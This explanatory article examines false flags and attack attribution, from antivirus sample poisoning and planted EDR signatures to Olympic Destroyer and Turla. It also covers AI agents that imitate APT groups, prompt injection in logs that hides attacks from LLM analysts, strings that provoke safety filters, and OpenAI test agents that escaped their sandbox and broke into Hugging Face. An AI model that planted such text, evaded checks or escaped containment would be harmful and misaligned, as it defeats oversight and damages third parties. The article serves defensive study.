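There is good evidence that somebody attacked antivirus companies in this way. Microsoft published its own case, AVG's former technology chief described about four waves of bad samples a year for roughly four years, ending in early 2013, and Avast found doctored network drivers. The evidence against Kaspersky is much thinner. It came from two anonymous former employees who gave no detailed account of any specific attack, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. AVG's dates roughly match the peak period the former employees described, but they would also fit any other culprit active in those years. Avast's chief operating officer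 suspected malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. Sharov doubted the accusation and questioned its timing, which coincided with poor relations between Russia and the United States.

Vendors could reduce the danger without knowing who was responsible. Sharov advised companies to analyse every file themselves instead of relying on a rival's verdict. That takes a lot of work, and vendors share samples to avoid having to examine every new file. Reuters reported in 2015 that companies had become less willing to accept each other's verdicts and were spending more on eliminating false positives. Security executives told Reuters that such errors had become much less of a problem.

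### Making security products delete databases

An attacker can skip the poisoning if the defence already has a signature they can exploit. Bar and Cohen (2023), in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*, looked for such signatures in endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor individual computers and remove threats from them. Bar and Cohen work for SafeBreach, which sells tools for testing defences. They cut malicious files down to the smallest remnant that still triggered automatic deletion. One remnant was only 15 characters long and harmless by itself.

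The attacker next had to get a pattern into a file that mattered. Web servers log text supplied by visitors, which is the weakness Cid exploited in 2007 to get innocent addresses banned. Databases behind websites store what visitors enter into forms. In the demonstrations, Microsoft Defender and Kaspersky's product for Linux found the pattern and deleted the whole log or database, although the attacker had never logged in. Since one file can hold many customers' records, a single hostile entry could delete them all. Defender also deleted its own record of detections.

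The products that they tested behaved differently:

| Product | Result with planted patterns |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | Deleted logs and databases |
| Kaspersky EDR for Linux | Deleted logs and databases |
| Trend Micro | Reacted only to a pattern at the very start of a file |
| Avast and AVG | Scanned only files with certain extensions |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne | Not vulnerable to this method |

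Vumetric's *Researchers claim Windows Defender can be fooled into deleting databases* (2024) adds that the victim could not undo the deletion with the security tools, so the victim would have to restore the data from a backup.

Microsoft found the problem hard to fix. Its first patch, in April 2023, seemed to stop the remote deletion of databases until Bar and Cohen found a way around it. A second patch followed in December. According to Bar and Cohen's *EDR = Erase Data Remotely* (2024), the methods that still worked by early 2024 covered all four database products they listed (MySQL, MariaDB, PostgreSQL and MongoDB) and several kinds of server log.

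The December patch also created a new weakness. It made Defender leave files alone if they had the format of a certain type of MySQL table. Bar and Cohen gave a known malicious script the same outward features, and Defender no longer detected it. An exception that prevents wrongful deletion can therefore let real malware go undetected, unless the defence can reliably tell a real database from an imitation.

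Microsoft replied to the third report that it had improved its detection logic and built-in exclusions to reduce the risk, but did not say which of the remaining methods this stopped. It had earlier rated these methods as a moderate denial-of-service problem. It also pointed out that customers can set Defender to quarantine files instead of acting on them automatically, but a website would still stop working if its database were quarantined. Kaspersky replied that the case was not a security vulnerability and released no patch, but said it was planning some improvements.

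Bar and Cohen described demonstrations and named no real victims, so they showed that the method was possible but not whether criminals have used it. They attributed the resistance of the last three vendors in the table to machine learning, which classifies a file by features learned from many examples instead of searching for one fixed pattern. This protects only against planted patterns. In 2022 their colleague Or Yair used a different trick, which makes the product check one file and then delete another. Dark Reading's *For Cyberattackers, Popular EDR Tools Can Turn into Destructive Data Wipers* reported that it worked on six of 11 products, including SentinelOne's.

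Learned detectors also depend on their training examples, which an attacker may be able to supply. Newsome and colleagues gave the example of a spam filter that learns from the messages its user marks as spam. A spammer could fill messages with phrases that normally appear in job offers. If the user marks enough of these messages as spam, the filter may later discard a real job offer.

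## How well can an attacker imitate someone else?

A forger needs only a bank's address to get the bank blocked. Getting a particular hacking group or government blamed for an attack takes more, because analysts look at much more than addresses, and the forger has to leave traces that they connect with that party. Attribution, the judgement of who is responsible for an attack, can draw on at least seven kinds of evidence, some of which are much harder to fake than others.

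### What each kind of evidence costs to fake

Much of the evidence comes from the malicious file itself. The tools that build a program copy details of the programmer's computer into it, such as timestamps, file paths and sometimes a user name. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (2019), these details are good evidence if the attackers overlooked them. But attackers can also plant them. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016), by Brian Bartholomew and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of Kaspersky Lab, collects cases of such deception. Kaspersky's summary of the paper (2016) lists false timestamps, phrases in other languages, planted malware and attackers who posed as groups that did not exist. A state can also invent an online hacktivist group and have it claim credit for the attack, which requires no programming, according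 to an interview on the Carnegie Endowment's website (2017).

The table lists types of evidence roughly from easiest to hardest to forge. The order is a judgement based mainly on the cases that follow, and a lucky break-in can make evidence near the bottom easy to forge.

| Evidence | Cheap forgery | What a convincing forgery needs |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Foreign words left in the code | Text that a native speaker would accept |
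| Working hours | False timestamps | Operators who really keep another country's hours |
| Code | Copied fragments or public tools | A copy that agrees with the rest of the file |
| TTPs | Following a group's published profile | The group's unpublished habits and private malware |
| Infrastructure | Renting from the same hosting company | Control of the group's own servers |
| Motive | A false claim of responsibility | A victim that the framed party would want to attack |
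| Secret intelligence | A planted rumour | Knowing what the spies can see, and deceiving them there |

A careless forger can get even the first row wrong. An interviewee told The Cipher Brief, a security news site, that Iranian hackers often used Arabic when they attacked American banks, and that linguists and other intelligence sources eventually exposed them. Working hours have probably become easier to fake, though, because a software agent can work whatever hours its operator chooses.

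Intelligence services can look beyond the technical traces, for instance by intercepting the attackers' conversations. The Cipher Brief therefore argues that a false flag may be meant to weaken the public's confidence in an accusation rather than to fool these services. A defence that responds within seconds has only files, traffic and a record of behaviour, so it depends mostly on the evidence in the upper rows.

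### The forged header in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, the day the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, someone attacked the Games with malware that erased files across victims' networks. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer. Kaspersky's analysts had access to an affected server in a local hotel and published their findings on Securelist, the company's research blog. Analysts at other companies had already noticed similarities with Chinese groups and with Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea.

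The first similarity was that Olympic Destroyer and an older Lazarus program both destroyed files by overwriting them with zeroes, 4,096 bytes at a time. But the Lazarus program then renamed and deleted each file, while Olympic Destroyer did not, and Kaspersky considered the similarity a weak link between the two.

The next clue, a Rich header, looked much stronger. Microsoft's programming tools write this hidden block into most of the programs they build. It lists the tools and versions that produced the program and how many parts came from each. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in a Lazarus file. Security Affairs, a news site, quotes Kaspersky as saying that its similarity-matching system found a "100% match" with known Lazarus components and no overlap with any other file the company had, clean or malicious. A defence that chose its target by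 this match would have chosen Lazarus, however close a match it required.

Kaspersky's analysts then checked the wiper's header against its code. The header listed parts built with Visual Studio 6, a version of Microsoft's tools from the 1990s. But the code referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and it included start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. A nearly identical program built with the 2010 version had a completely different header. The analysts concluded that the attackers had copied the wiper's header from a Lazarus file.

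A second copy of the wiper, which somebody in France uploaded to a scanning service on the day of the attack, supported this. Its header looked genuine, and its timestamp was 10:42, less than two hours after the attack on the hotels at around 9:00 GMT. It also lacked the other copy's 60-minute delay before shutdown. Kaspersky's analysts inferred that the attackers had built this version in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header. They acknowledged that the timestamp might be false, but the argument about the 2010 start-up code does not depend on it.

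Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) reports another mismatch. Malware in the North Korean attacks was protected by passwords of more than 30 characters, while Olympic Destroyer used "123". The forgers had copied an obscure clue exactly but neglected this obvious one. They could also have avoided the main contradiction by building the wiper with the old tools, which would have taken more work but no secret knowledge. Future forgers can learn from the published accounts of how these ones were caught.

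Kaspersky noticed the matching header on 13 February but did not accuse anyone, because the match seemed "too good to be true". It reported that the header was forged on 8 March, 27 days after the attack. This removed the main evidence against Lazarus but did not identify the real attackers. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called the attribution an open question, though it noted that the attackers' choice of a VPN service and a hosting company resembled that of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in an online collection of cyber-law cases, cites a statement of 19 October 2020 in which the British government publicly blamed Russia. That was 32 months after the attack, but the government may have reached its conclusion much earlier.

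### Turla and the stolen Iranian tools

An attacker can steal another group's tools instead of forging them. Turla, a spying group that Western agencies suspect is based in Russia, stole tools from an Iranian group.

In November 2017 and January 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that Turla was using two spying tools, Neuron and Nautilus. NCSC's *Advisory* (2019), published on 21 October 2019, corrected that account, reporting that the tools were "very likely Iranian in origin" and that the people behind them almost certainly did not know Turla was using them. The NSA (2019), which had worked on the investigation, published the same findings that day.

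Turla had broken into computers the Iranian group used to run its operations, and copied files and recordings of the operators' keystrokes. This gave it lists of the group's victims, passwords for its systems and the code to build its own versions of Neuron. Turla also got into the control panels the Iranians used to manage their victims' computers, and ordered those computers to download Turla's tools. The imitation was better than anything in Olympic Destroyer because the code and servers actually belonged to the Iranian group.

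Symantec, which calls Turla "Waterbug", described one such attack in *Waterbug* (June 2019). The Iranian group had been inside a Middle Eastern organisation's network since at least November 2017. On 11 January 2018 a tool linked to Turla appeared on one of the organisation's computers. The next day that computer downloaded a password-stealing program from a server known to belong to the Iranians.

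Symantec attributed the program to Turla for several reasons. It was a heavily altered public tool, and Turla often made such alterations. It was wrapped in a way that Symantec had seen only in Turla's malware, and a Turla tool had installed the only other known copy in a 2017 attack. Turla also used its own servers to attack other computers on the same network.

Part of this argument relied on an earlier attribution that turned out to be mistaken. Symantec believed that only Turla used this wrapping, partly because it had also found the wrapping on an installer for Neuron, which it considered Turla's own tool. Four months later, the British and American agencies said that Neuron was Iranian. Symantec was probably still right about the attack, because it had other evidence and the agencies confirmed that Turla had taken over Iranian servers.

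The agencies cited two main signs that two groups were at work. In some cases, someone had installed a spying tool from an address linked to Iranian hackers, and servers linked to Turla later connected to the same copy. Turla also searched for Iranian backdoors in at least 35 countries, and one recovered log covered more than 3,500 addresses. The Iranian operators would presumably have known where their own backdoors were.

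Nobody has established that Turla wanted the Iranians to take the blame. Symantec considered a false flag possible but asked why Turla would then have used its own servers against the same victim. Turla may only have wanted a way into the victim's network, or it may have found the Iranian intrusion while preparing its own and used it to cause some confusion. According to SC Media, Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, described an 18-month campaign in which Turla used the Iranian tools for its own aims.

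The motive makes little difference to an automated defence. Blocking the Iranian server on 12 January would have stopped the download whoever ordered it. Breaking into the server in retaliation would have hit a group that had not ordered the download. That group was hardly innocent, though, since it was spying on the same victim. Conversely, before October 2019, a defence that treated Neuron as proof of Turla's presence would have blamed Turla for Iranian break-ins.

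Symantec published its account 17 months after the download, and the agencies followed after 21 months. This case and Olympic Destroyer became public because the attackers left contradictions behind. A false flag without contradictions would still be recorded as someone else's attack, so the known cases cannot show how often false flags succeed.

### AI agents that act as state hackers

Turla had to break into another spying group to imitate it so well. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested a much easier method, in which an AI agent reads a public description of a hacking group and behaves as described. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled and usually state-backed group.

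They chose five such groups, three Russian (APT28, APT29 and Sandworm), one Chinese (APT41) and one North Korean (Lazarus). For each group, they wrote a prompt based on its page in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques and the groups known to use them. The prompt described the group's identity, aims and favourite techniques, with example commands. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, running in software that let it carry out commands.

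The agents attacked two simulated networks. One represented a technology company with about 20 machines, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 between them. An AI defender had 30 minutes to prepare each network before the attack began. The defender ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by the security company Alias Robotics. Each of the five groups was tested on both networks against both defenders, for a total of 20 runs of about six hours each.

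The attackers won all ten runs on the company network, where they took over between two and twelve machines. They won none on the other network, which had strict divisions between its parts. In nine of those runs they took over no machines, and in the tenth they took two after the defender's session had ended.

Balassone and colleagues then compared the techniques they observed in the ten company-network runs with each group's ATT&CK profile. The table combines each group's two runs.

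| Imitated group | Techniques observed | Found in the group's profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| Sandworm | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

The agents began all 20 runs by scanning for machines, looking for the services running on them and trying to guess passwords, whichever group they were imitating. In eight of the ten company runs they also took over Velociraptor, the tool the defenders used to manage their computers, and sent commands through it. None of the five profiles includes this technique. It would complicate any search for the source, because the hostile commands came from the defenders' trusted system.

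Balassone and colleagues concluded that "false-flag operations become trivially accessible to any actor with model access". They also argued that investigators can no longer rely on tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) to tell one group from another.

### Defenders that locked themselves out

The defending agents did a lot of damage on their own. One Opus 4.6 defender's script for securing the Windows workstations left a readable password in a temporary folder, where the attacker found it. Another Opus 4.6 defender noticed the intruder within 21 minutes but caused five incidents itself by tightening security too aggressively. A defender running alias2-mini locked itself out by changing the rules for remote login, while the attacker went on to take over ten machines. Others applied firewall rules to the wrong network connection or left open the ports that the attacker was using.

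These agents had instructions to keep every system available and to test their changes step by step. Nobody tricked them into these mistakes, whereas Enriquez deliberately provoked the lockout in his test of Microsoft Defender. An intruder who knew that such agents react hastily could try to provoke the same errors, but the experiment did not test that.

Balassone and colleagues blamed scripts that the agents improvised without understanding the network, and recommended using responses that someone has checked in advance. Such responses would probably have prevented the forgotten password, but they give less protection against forgery, because an attacker can trigger a standard response too, as Enriquez did.

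Replacing preset passwords before the attack started was the most useful thing a defender did. Whenever a defender left them on its security tools, the attacker turned those tools against it. Changing a password also cannot hit the wrong party as a strike can, because the defender doesn't have to decide who is attacking.

### Would anyone have been fooled?

Balassone and colleagues wrote that investigators could plausibly mistake their agents for the real groups, but they did not ask any analyst or attribution system to name the culprit. They also did not test whether a defender would strike the wrong party. The defenders' instructions even forbade them to cut off remote access to the attacker's machine if they found it, because the exercise had to continue.

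The matching figures cannot stand in for such a test. To an investigator, a trace is evidence for APT29 only so far as APT29 is more likely to leave it than someone else is:

P( trace | APT29 ) / P( trace | another attacker )

If every group leaves the trace equally often, the ratio is 1 and the trace doesn't help identify who left it. Estimating how well the 80 percent match identifies APT29 would require knowing how well the same activity matches the other four profiles. An agent with no assigned identity would be another useful comparison. Balassone and colleagues report neither comparison. If the APT29 agent's techniques also matched APT28's profile at 75 percent, an investigator would have little reason to prefer one group to the other.

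Their own tables suggest that the overlap is large. Attacking a public-facing application, tunnelling traffic, adding a login key and reading a machine's network settings all count as matches under all five profiles. They also name three techniques that set the groups apart late in an attack, each of which turned up under at least one other identity:

| Technique | Group it supposedly marks | Also seen under |
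|---|---|---|
| Logging in with a stolen password fingerprint | APT28 | APT41, Sandworm and Lazarus, among others |
| Copying passwords by posing as a domain controller | APT29 | Sandworm |
| Tampering with the login system to capture passwords | APT41 | APT28 |

The figures also measure only precision, the share of an agent's techniques that appear in the profile. An agent that used three techniques, all of them listed, would score 100 percent. Recall, the share of the relevant profile that an agent used, was only 4 to 34 percent. Balassone and colleagues admit in their discussion that the agents' footprints "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that investigators could mistake one for the other.

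The comparison is also partly circular. The prompts came from the same public profiles that later served as the answer key, so a high score shows in part that the model followed its instructions. A real forger would also work from public profiles, which makes this a fair test of how easily someone can copy them. But investigators know things about these groups that are not in ATT&CK, and they study each group's private malware, which the agents did not have. The agents also did not try to cover their traces, although Sandworm's prompt listed Olympic Destroyer among the group's attacks and described the clues planted in it. The model that carried out the attacks also drafted the reports used for scoring, which a human then reviewed.

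The identical opening moves may also be partly due to the set-up. Every agent on a given network received the same task and started from the same machine, with no access to the network under attack. Real groups often begin with a deceptive email or a compromised supplier. All the main runs used the same attacking model and software framework. A preliminary check with a second framework reproduced recognisable behaviour for APT28 and APT29. Balassone and colleagues describe that framework as independently developed, but its two named developers are among the paper's authors.

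Several other authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops such agents and supplies alias2-mini to governments and defenders, and one works for the company that provided the simulated networks. The paper declares no competing interests. A company that sells AI for cyber defence benefits from the belief that AI attackers have made older methods obsolete. These ties do not make the results wrong, but somebody without that interest should repeat the experiment.

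Even if the results hold, AI agents that all behave alike would make it harder for investigators to name any group, but that does not mean investigators would name the wrong one. A defence that sees only generic opening moves should report an unknown attacker. Those moves become dangerous when the defence has to pick the closest known group, because a few easily added clues could then decide which one it picks. The paper also shows that copying the published part of a group's habits takes little more than a prompt, so a match with a public profile is poor grounds for choosing a target.

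### Nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face

Attribution can be slow even when nobody is trying to frame anyone. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, an intruder broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent system", but at that point the company did not know whose system it was.

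The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking skills. They had escaped from an isolated test network and were looking for material that would help them solve their tasks. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI did not know this at first. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, but nobody yet connected it to the break-in.

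The next day, OpenAI's investigators found login credentials for Hugging Face in files that the agents had stored in a third party's account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the third-party account and the name of a server at OpenAI. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

A server name alone would have been weak evidence, because a forger can plant one. The credentials were much stronger evidence, because OpenAI had found them among its own agents' files and Hugging Face independently knew that an attacker had taken them. Neither company could have made that comparison alone. This is OpenAI's account of its own failure, though it had outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate key findings. OpenAI also concedes that some early signals could have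 prompted a faster response. On 27 June, for example, staff traced suspicious scanning to one of these tests and decided they did not need to stop it.

The next table compares the delays in the three cases.

| Attack | Step towards correct attribution | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic Destroyer, 9 February 2018 | Securelist exposes the forged header | 27 days |
| | Britain publicly blames Russia | 32 months |
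| Turla's use of an Iranian server, 12 January 2018 | *Waterbug* identifies Turla | 17 months |
| | NCSC and NSA describe the wider takeover | 21 months |
| Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents | 9 days |

Three cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and private investigators or governments may have known the answer sooner in the first two. But even nine days is about 6,000 times as long as the 128 seconds in Microsoft's example of an automatic response.

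An automatic counterattack during those nine days could easily have hit the wrong party. OpenAI's agents had taken over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for working inside Hugging Face's systems. They also stored stolen credentials and attack tools in someone else's account. Hugging Face could have blocked the application and the account with good reason, but wiping them would have harmed two owners whose property the agents had hijacked.

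## What changes when a language model weighs the evidence and acts?

Many companies now have a language model read the evidence of an attack before a person does. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes the usual design and names Microsoft Security Copilot and Google Security AI Workbench as examples. Software adds a batch of logs or alerts to the model's prompt and asks the model to label each event, summarise the incident or recommend a response. In some newer systems the model can also carry out the response.

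A signature can only match what somebody wrote into it, while a language model can combine weak clues from many sources and explain its verdict in plain English. But the model receives both evidence and instructions as text, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the model reads so that it treats the text as an instruction.

### Logs that the attacker helps to write

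Much of the text in a log comes from visitors, as did the text that Cid used in 2007 to get innocent addresses banned. This text can include user names, the page that a program asked for, the name the program gave itself and the domain names that a machine looked up.

The developers of the tools that Cid tricked could fix the flaw by tightening a pattern. That doesn't work for a model that reads ordinary language, because an attacker can phrase a false claim in endless ways. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends separating the fields a cloud provider generates from those the client supplies, then shortening and marking the client's text before a model sees it. Its own prototype separates the two kinds of field in only one place.

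### Hiding an attack from the model

Pandey and Bhujang tested four kinds of planted text against four levels of defence on three tasks, 48 conditions in all. For each condition they generated 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious, and added the text to one attacker-controlled field in every malicious entry. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, then read the entries.

The four kinds of text were direct orders to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority (for instance, that a security administrator had already approved the entry), fake formatting that made the entry seem to end with an official verdict, and orders disguised as encoded data. The direct orders never made the model label a malicious entry benign, and the disguised orders failed on every task. But when malicious entries contained a false claim of authority and no defences were in place, the model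 labelled 68 percent of them benign.

Fake formatting corrupted 96 percent of the model's summaries. The corrupted summaries usually left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. They rarely called the event benign outright, so a monitor that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed almost all of them.

The table shows how often the two effective methods succeeded. "Tags" mark each field as untrusted data. The last two defences also use the tags. One adds a filter that removes suspicious phrases, and the other limits the model to a few prepared answers.

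| Defence | False authority: labels | False authority: summaries | False authority: advice | Fake formatting: labels | Fake formatting: summaries | Fake formatting: advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 49% | 34% | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags | 15% | 44% | 11% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags and filter | 22% | 35% | 21% | 22% | 27% | 8% |
| Tags and fixed answers | 33% | 24% | 20% | 16% | 38% | 10% |

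Across all four kinds of text, average success fell from 26.6 percent with no defences to 11.8 percent with fixed answers, the strongest defence overall. The average for the two kinds in the table fell from 50.5 to 23.5 percent, which is a better guide to what a competent attacker could expect because the other two hardly worked. Fixed answers limit what the model can answer, but the planted text can still influence which answer it picks, and they did worse than tags alone when the model had to label entries that claimed false authority.

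These figures come from one small, dated model reading invented logs. The model could not run commands or look anything up, and the attacker could not adjust the text after seeing the response. Results like these also go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang used earlier research to build a simulated analyst, which predicted that direct orders would hide 92 percent of malicious entries from an undefended model, but the real figure was zero.

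Newer models may learn to resist false authority, but attackers can change their methods. *ALIBI* (2026) describes malware that carries a coherent cover story instead of an order. The story presents the program as a legitimate security tool and gives an innocent reason for each suspicious feature, so a model can follow its original instructions and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Little evidence so far shows that real attackers use such methods. *ALIBI* mentions a 2025 malware sample called Skynet, whose planted instruction failed because the model recognised and refused it. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) also mentions a single sample found in the wild, possibly the same one.

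### Framing an innocent system

All of these attacks hide malicious activity. Pandey and Bhujang planted no text in the 80 harmless entries of each condition and measured success only on the malicious ones, so their results don't show how often planted text would make a model accuse an innocent system. An attacker who wants to frame a system needs the model to produce a false positive, not miss an attack, and usually needs that false positive to implicate a chosen victim.

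Framing an innocent system may be easy, because a framer only has to add suspicious evidence, whereas someone hiding an attack has to explain away evidence that is already there. Language models also raise false alarms when nobody is trying to trick them. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) found that models wrongly flagged harmless software more often than they missed malicious software. The models sometimes reported suspicious network activity that the code did not contain.

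Text that an attacker writes to mislead the model is normally logged with the attacker's own traffic. To frame a hospital, the text would have to make the model ignore the source address logged beside it and blame the hospital, which appears only in the text. Forging the source address would remove that obstacle, but most such text travels over connections that cannot be completed from a forged address.

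No known preprint from 2025 or 2026 reports an experiment that measures the use of logs to frame innocent systems. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025), which presents an intrusion detector built on language models, assumes that nobody has tampered with the logs. It tests planted log entries, but only as a way to escape detection.

The closest results come from AI agents that maintain computer systems. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which crafted requests planted misleading data in the records of a group of servers. The agents relied on those records and compromised the servers they were meant to maintain. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time on average against agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and that the planted text got past three prompt-injection detectors. Cleaning the records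 according to their known structure stopped the attack without harming the agents' normal work. The experiment shows that planted evidence can make an agent harm its own side, but it didn't test whether such evidence can make an agent blame a third party, because these agents were managing servers and not looking for culprits.

A demonstration in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) also comes close. An AI agent examined a disk that investigators had seized from a suspect, and text in one of the files led it to write content the suspect had chosen onto the examiner's workstation. A suspect could use this to discredit the investigation. The text was in plain view, but the demonstration assumed that the examiner would read the agent's answer without studying the underlying data in depth.

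### Provoking false alarms in AI safety filters

Researchers have measured provoked false positives directly in safety filters, which screen requests to a chatbot and block dangerous ones. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short strings that would make a filter block harmless requests. If *f(x)* = 1 means that the filter blocks request *x*, the attacker wants a string *s* for which

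*f(x)* = 0 but *f(x + s)* = 1

for as many harmless requests as possible. The search started from an openly dangerous request and repeatedly changed or removed words. It favoured versions that were short and no longer looked dangerous but still set off the filter.

| Target | What the attacker could do | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Inspect the model's internal numbers | 97–99% |
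| Llama Guard 3 | Only send requests and read the replies | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 | Only send requests and read the replies | 53% |
| GPT-4o | Only send requests and read the replies | 16% |
| GPT-4o | Reuse strings made for Llama Guard 3 | 0.7% |

These figures are for strings placed at the end of a request. Anyone can download Llama Guard 3, so an attacker can study it closely. It was also easier to trigger than the first Llama Guard, which suggests that its developers did not test for this kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o resisted better because it reasons more before answering, but they did not test this.

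They also tried two existing defences on the downloadable models. The defences cut the attack's success rate to around 40 percent at best, but with them in place the filters caught fewer than 30 percent of dangerous requests and blocked more than 10 percent of harmless ones even without an attack.

The results apply only partly to logs. Zhang and colleagues' attacker must get the string into the victim's own requests, for instance through a software flaw or a malicious template, whereas anyone can write to a public server's log. But the strings worked less well in long requests, and a batch of logs is long. A false alarm in a network defence can also cut off a whole organisation, rather than block a single request as it would in a chatbot.

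Zhang and colleagues also corrupted the models' training, much as earlier attackers had poisoned systems that learn signatures. After training on 20 bad examples, GPT-3.5 refused about 78 percent of harmless requests that contained an ordinary-looking trigger phrase. GPT-4o refused only 12.5 percent.

An attacker can overload a filter instead of fooling it. In *From Shield to Target* (2026), planted documents made the filters of AI agents reason at great length, slowing them by a factor of up to 148. Some filters let an action through when they run out of time or computing power, so the attack can disable the protection. If a filter blocks everything when it runs out, the attacker can use it to shut out legitimate users.

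### Naming a culprit

A defence that retaliates against a group or government must first identify it. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 published reports about 86 hacking groups. When asked which group a report described, the models were right 87 to 89 percent of the time. This tests reading more than attribution, because the analysts who wrote the reports had already reached a conclusion. When given only a group's name and description and asked for its country, the models were right 70 to 78 percent of the time.

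Mezzi and colleagues call the models inconsistent and overconfident, but their evidence for inconsistency is fairly weak. They repeated each task ten times, and the range of average scores was never wider than 0.02 for reading reports or 0.06 for answering from memory. However, the individual answers, which a defender acts on, can change even when the average stays the same.

Overconfidence is a matter of calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy:

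P( answer is correct | confidence = *p* ) = *p*

A well-calibrated model should be right on 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence. Mezzi and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for GPT-4o, the only one of the three models whose confidence they could extract. The gap was 0.16 for naming the group in a report and 0.19 for identifying a group's country. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the gap for countries to 0.38.

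After extra training, GPT-4o got almost none of its answers right when asked which software flaws each group had exploited, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.91. The size of the gap alone doesn't show whether a model is too confident or too cautious, but with accuracy near zero, GPT-4o must have been highly confident in wrong answers. A rule that allowed a strike whenever such a model was 90 percent confident would give innocent parties little protection.

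*AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) presents a system for attributing attacks. Several cooperating agents take the techniques, tools, addresses and dates seen in an attack and search a library of 2,199 past reports for similar cases. The system then names a likely group and writes a justification. On 30 newer reports, the best-scoring version named the right group in 19 cases (63 percent) and the right country in 26 (87 percent).

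Those figures make AURA look better than it would be in automatic use. Rani and Shukla let it answer three times and counted a success if any answer was right, but an automatic defence may have to act on one answer. AURA's accuracy on a single try was between 21 percent, if only one of the three answers was right in each successful case, and 63 percent, if all three were. The sample was also small, so the margin of error on the 63 percent runs from roughly 46 to 78 percent. And the evidence came from finished reports, which are probably tidier than what a defender sees during an attack.

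In one error, AURA attributed a Lazarus attack to Kimsuky, another North Korean group. Its justification relied partly on domain names that resembled those of a South Korean email provider, and anyone can register such a name. Rani and Shukla checked the justifications for fluency, clarity and similar qualities, but a justification can have those qualities and still support the wrong answer. AURA also gives no confidence score, so a defender cannot tell its strong attributions from its weak ones.

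Neither study used forged evidence. Mezzi and colleagues deliberately left attackers out, arguing that the models had serious problems even without them. Rani and Shukla discuss deception as a difficulty but did not test AURA with planted false clues. Such a test would now be easy to set up, because Balassone and colleagues got agents to imitate known groups with little more than a prompt.

### When the software can act

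A person can still catch a model's mistakes if it only gives advice, but when an agent acts, its mistakes can build on one another. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) describes an agent that received a routine request for a security check, then changed firewall rules and stopped services until the whole system was down. Each step looked reasonable on its own, and no attacker had interfered.

Fixing the permitted actions in advance is one way to limit the damage. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a design in which the model chooses from a closed list, and ordinary software then builds the command and checks its details. Even a permitted action can be dangerous in industrial systems, where a bad recommendation could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller.

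Agents with more freedom have had mixed results. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of defending simulated networks. In a military scenario, the attacker took all 16 machines when they were undefended but none when an AI defended them. In a company scenario, alias2-mini detected the intruder ten times faster than Opus 4.6 but failed to replace the passwords and locked itself out, as it also did in one of Balassone and colleagues' tests. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The researchers from Alias Robotics had no commercial reason to report this failure, at least.

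Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) measured how much false alarms hurt a defender that can act in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. Two of their agents had learned by trial and error in a simulation, and a third followed a simple rule, acting on every alert it recognised. None was a language model. Each agent defended a test network of 37 machines against an automated attacker for two hours, and could turn a machine off or cut it off from other parts of the network. Five people experienced in reading logs did the same job.

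In the runs shown below, simulated employees also used the network, and some of their ordinary work set off alerts. The score adds the harm from the attack to the disruption the defence caused, so a lower score is better. One version of the attacker went straight for the payroll server, while the other explored more widely.

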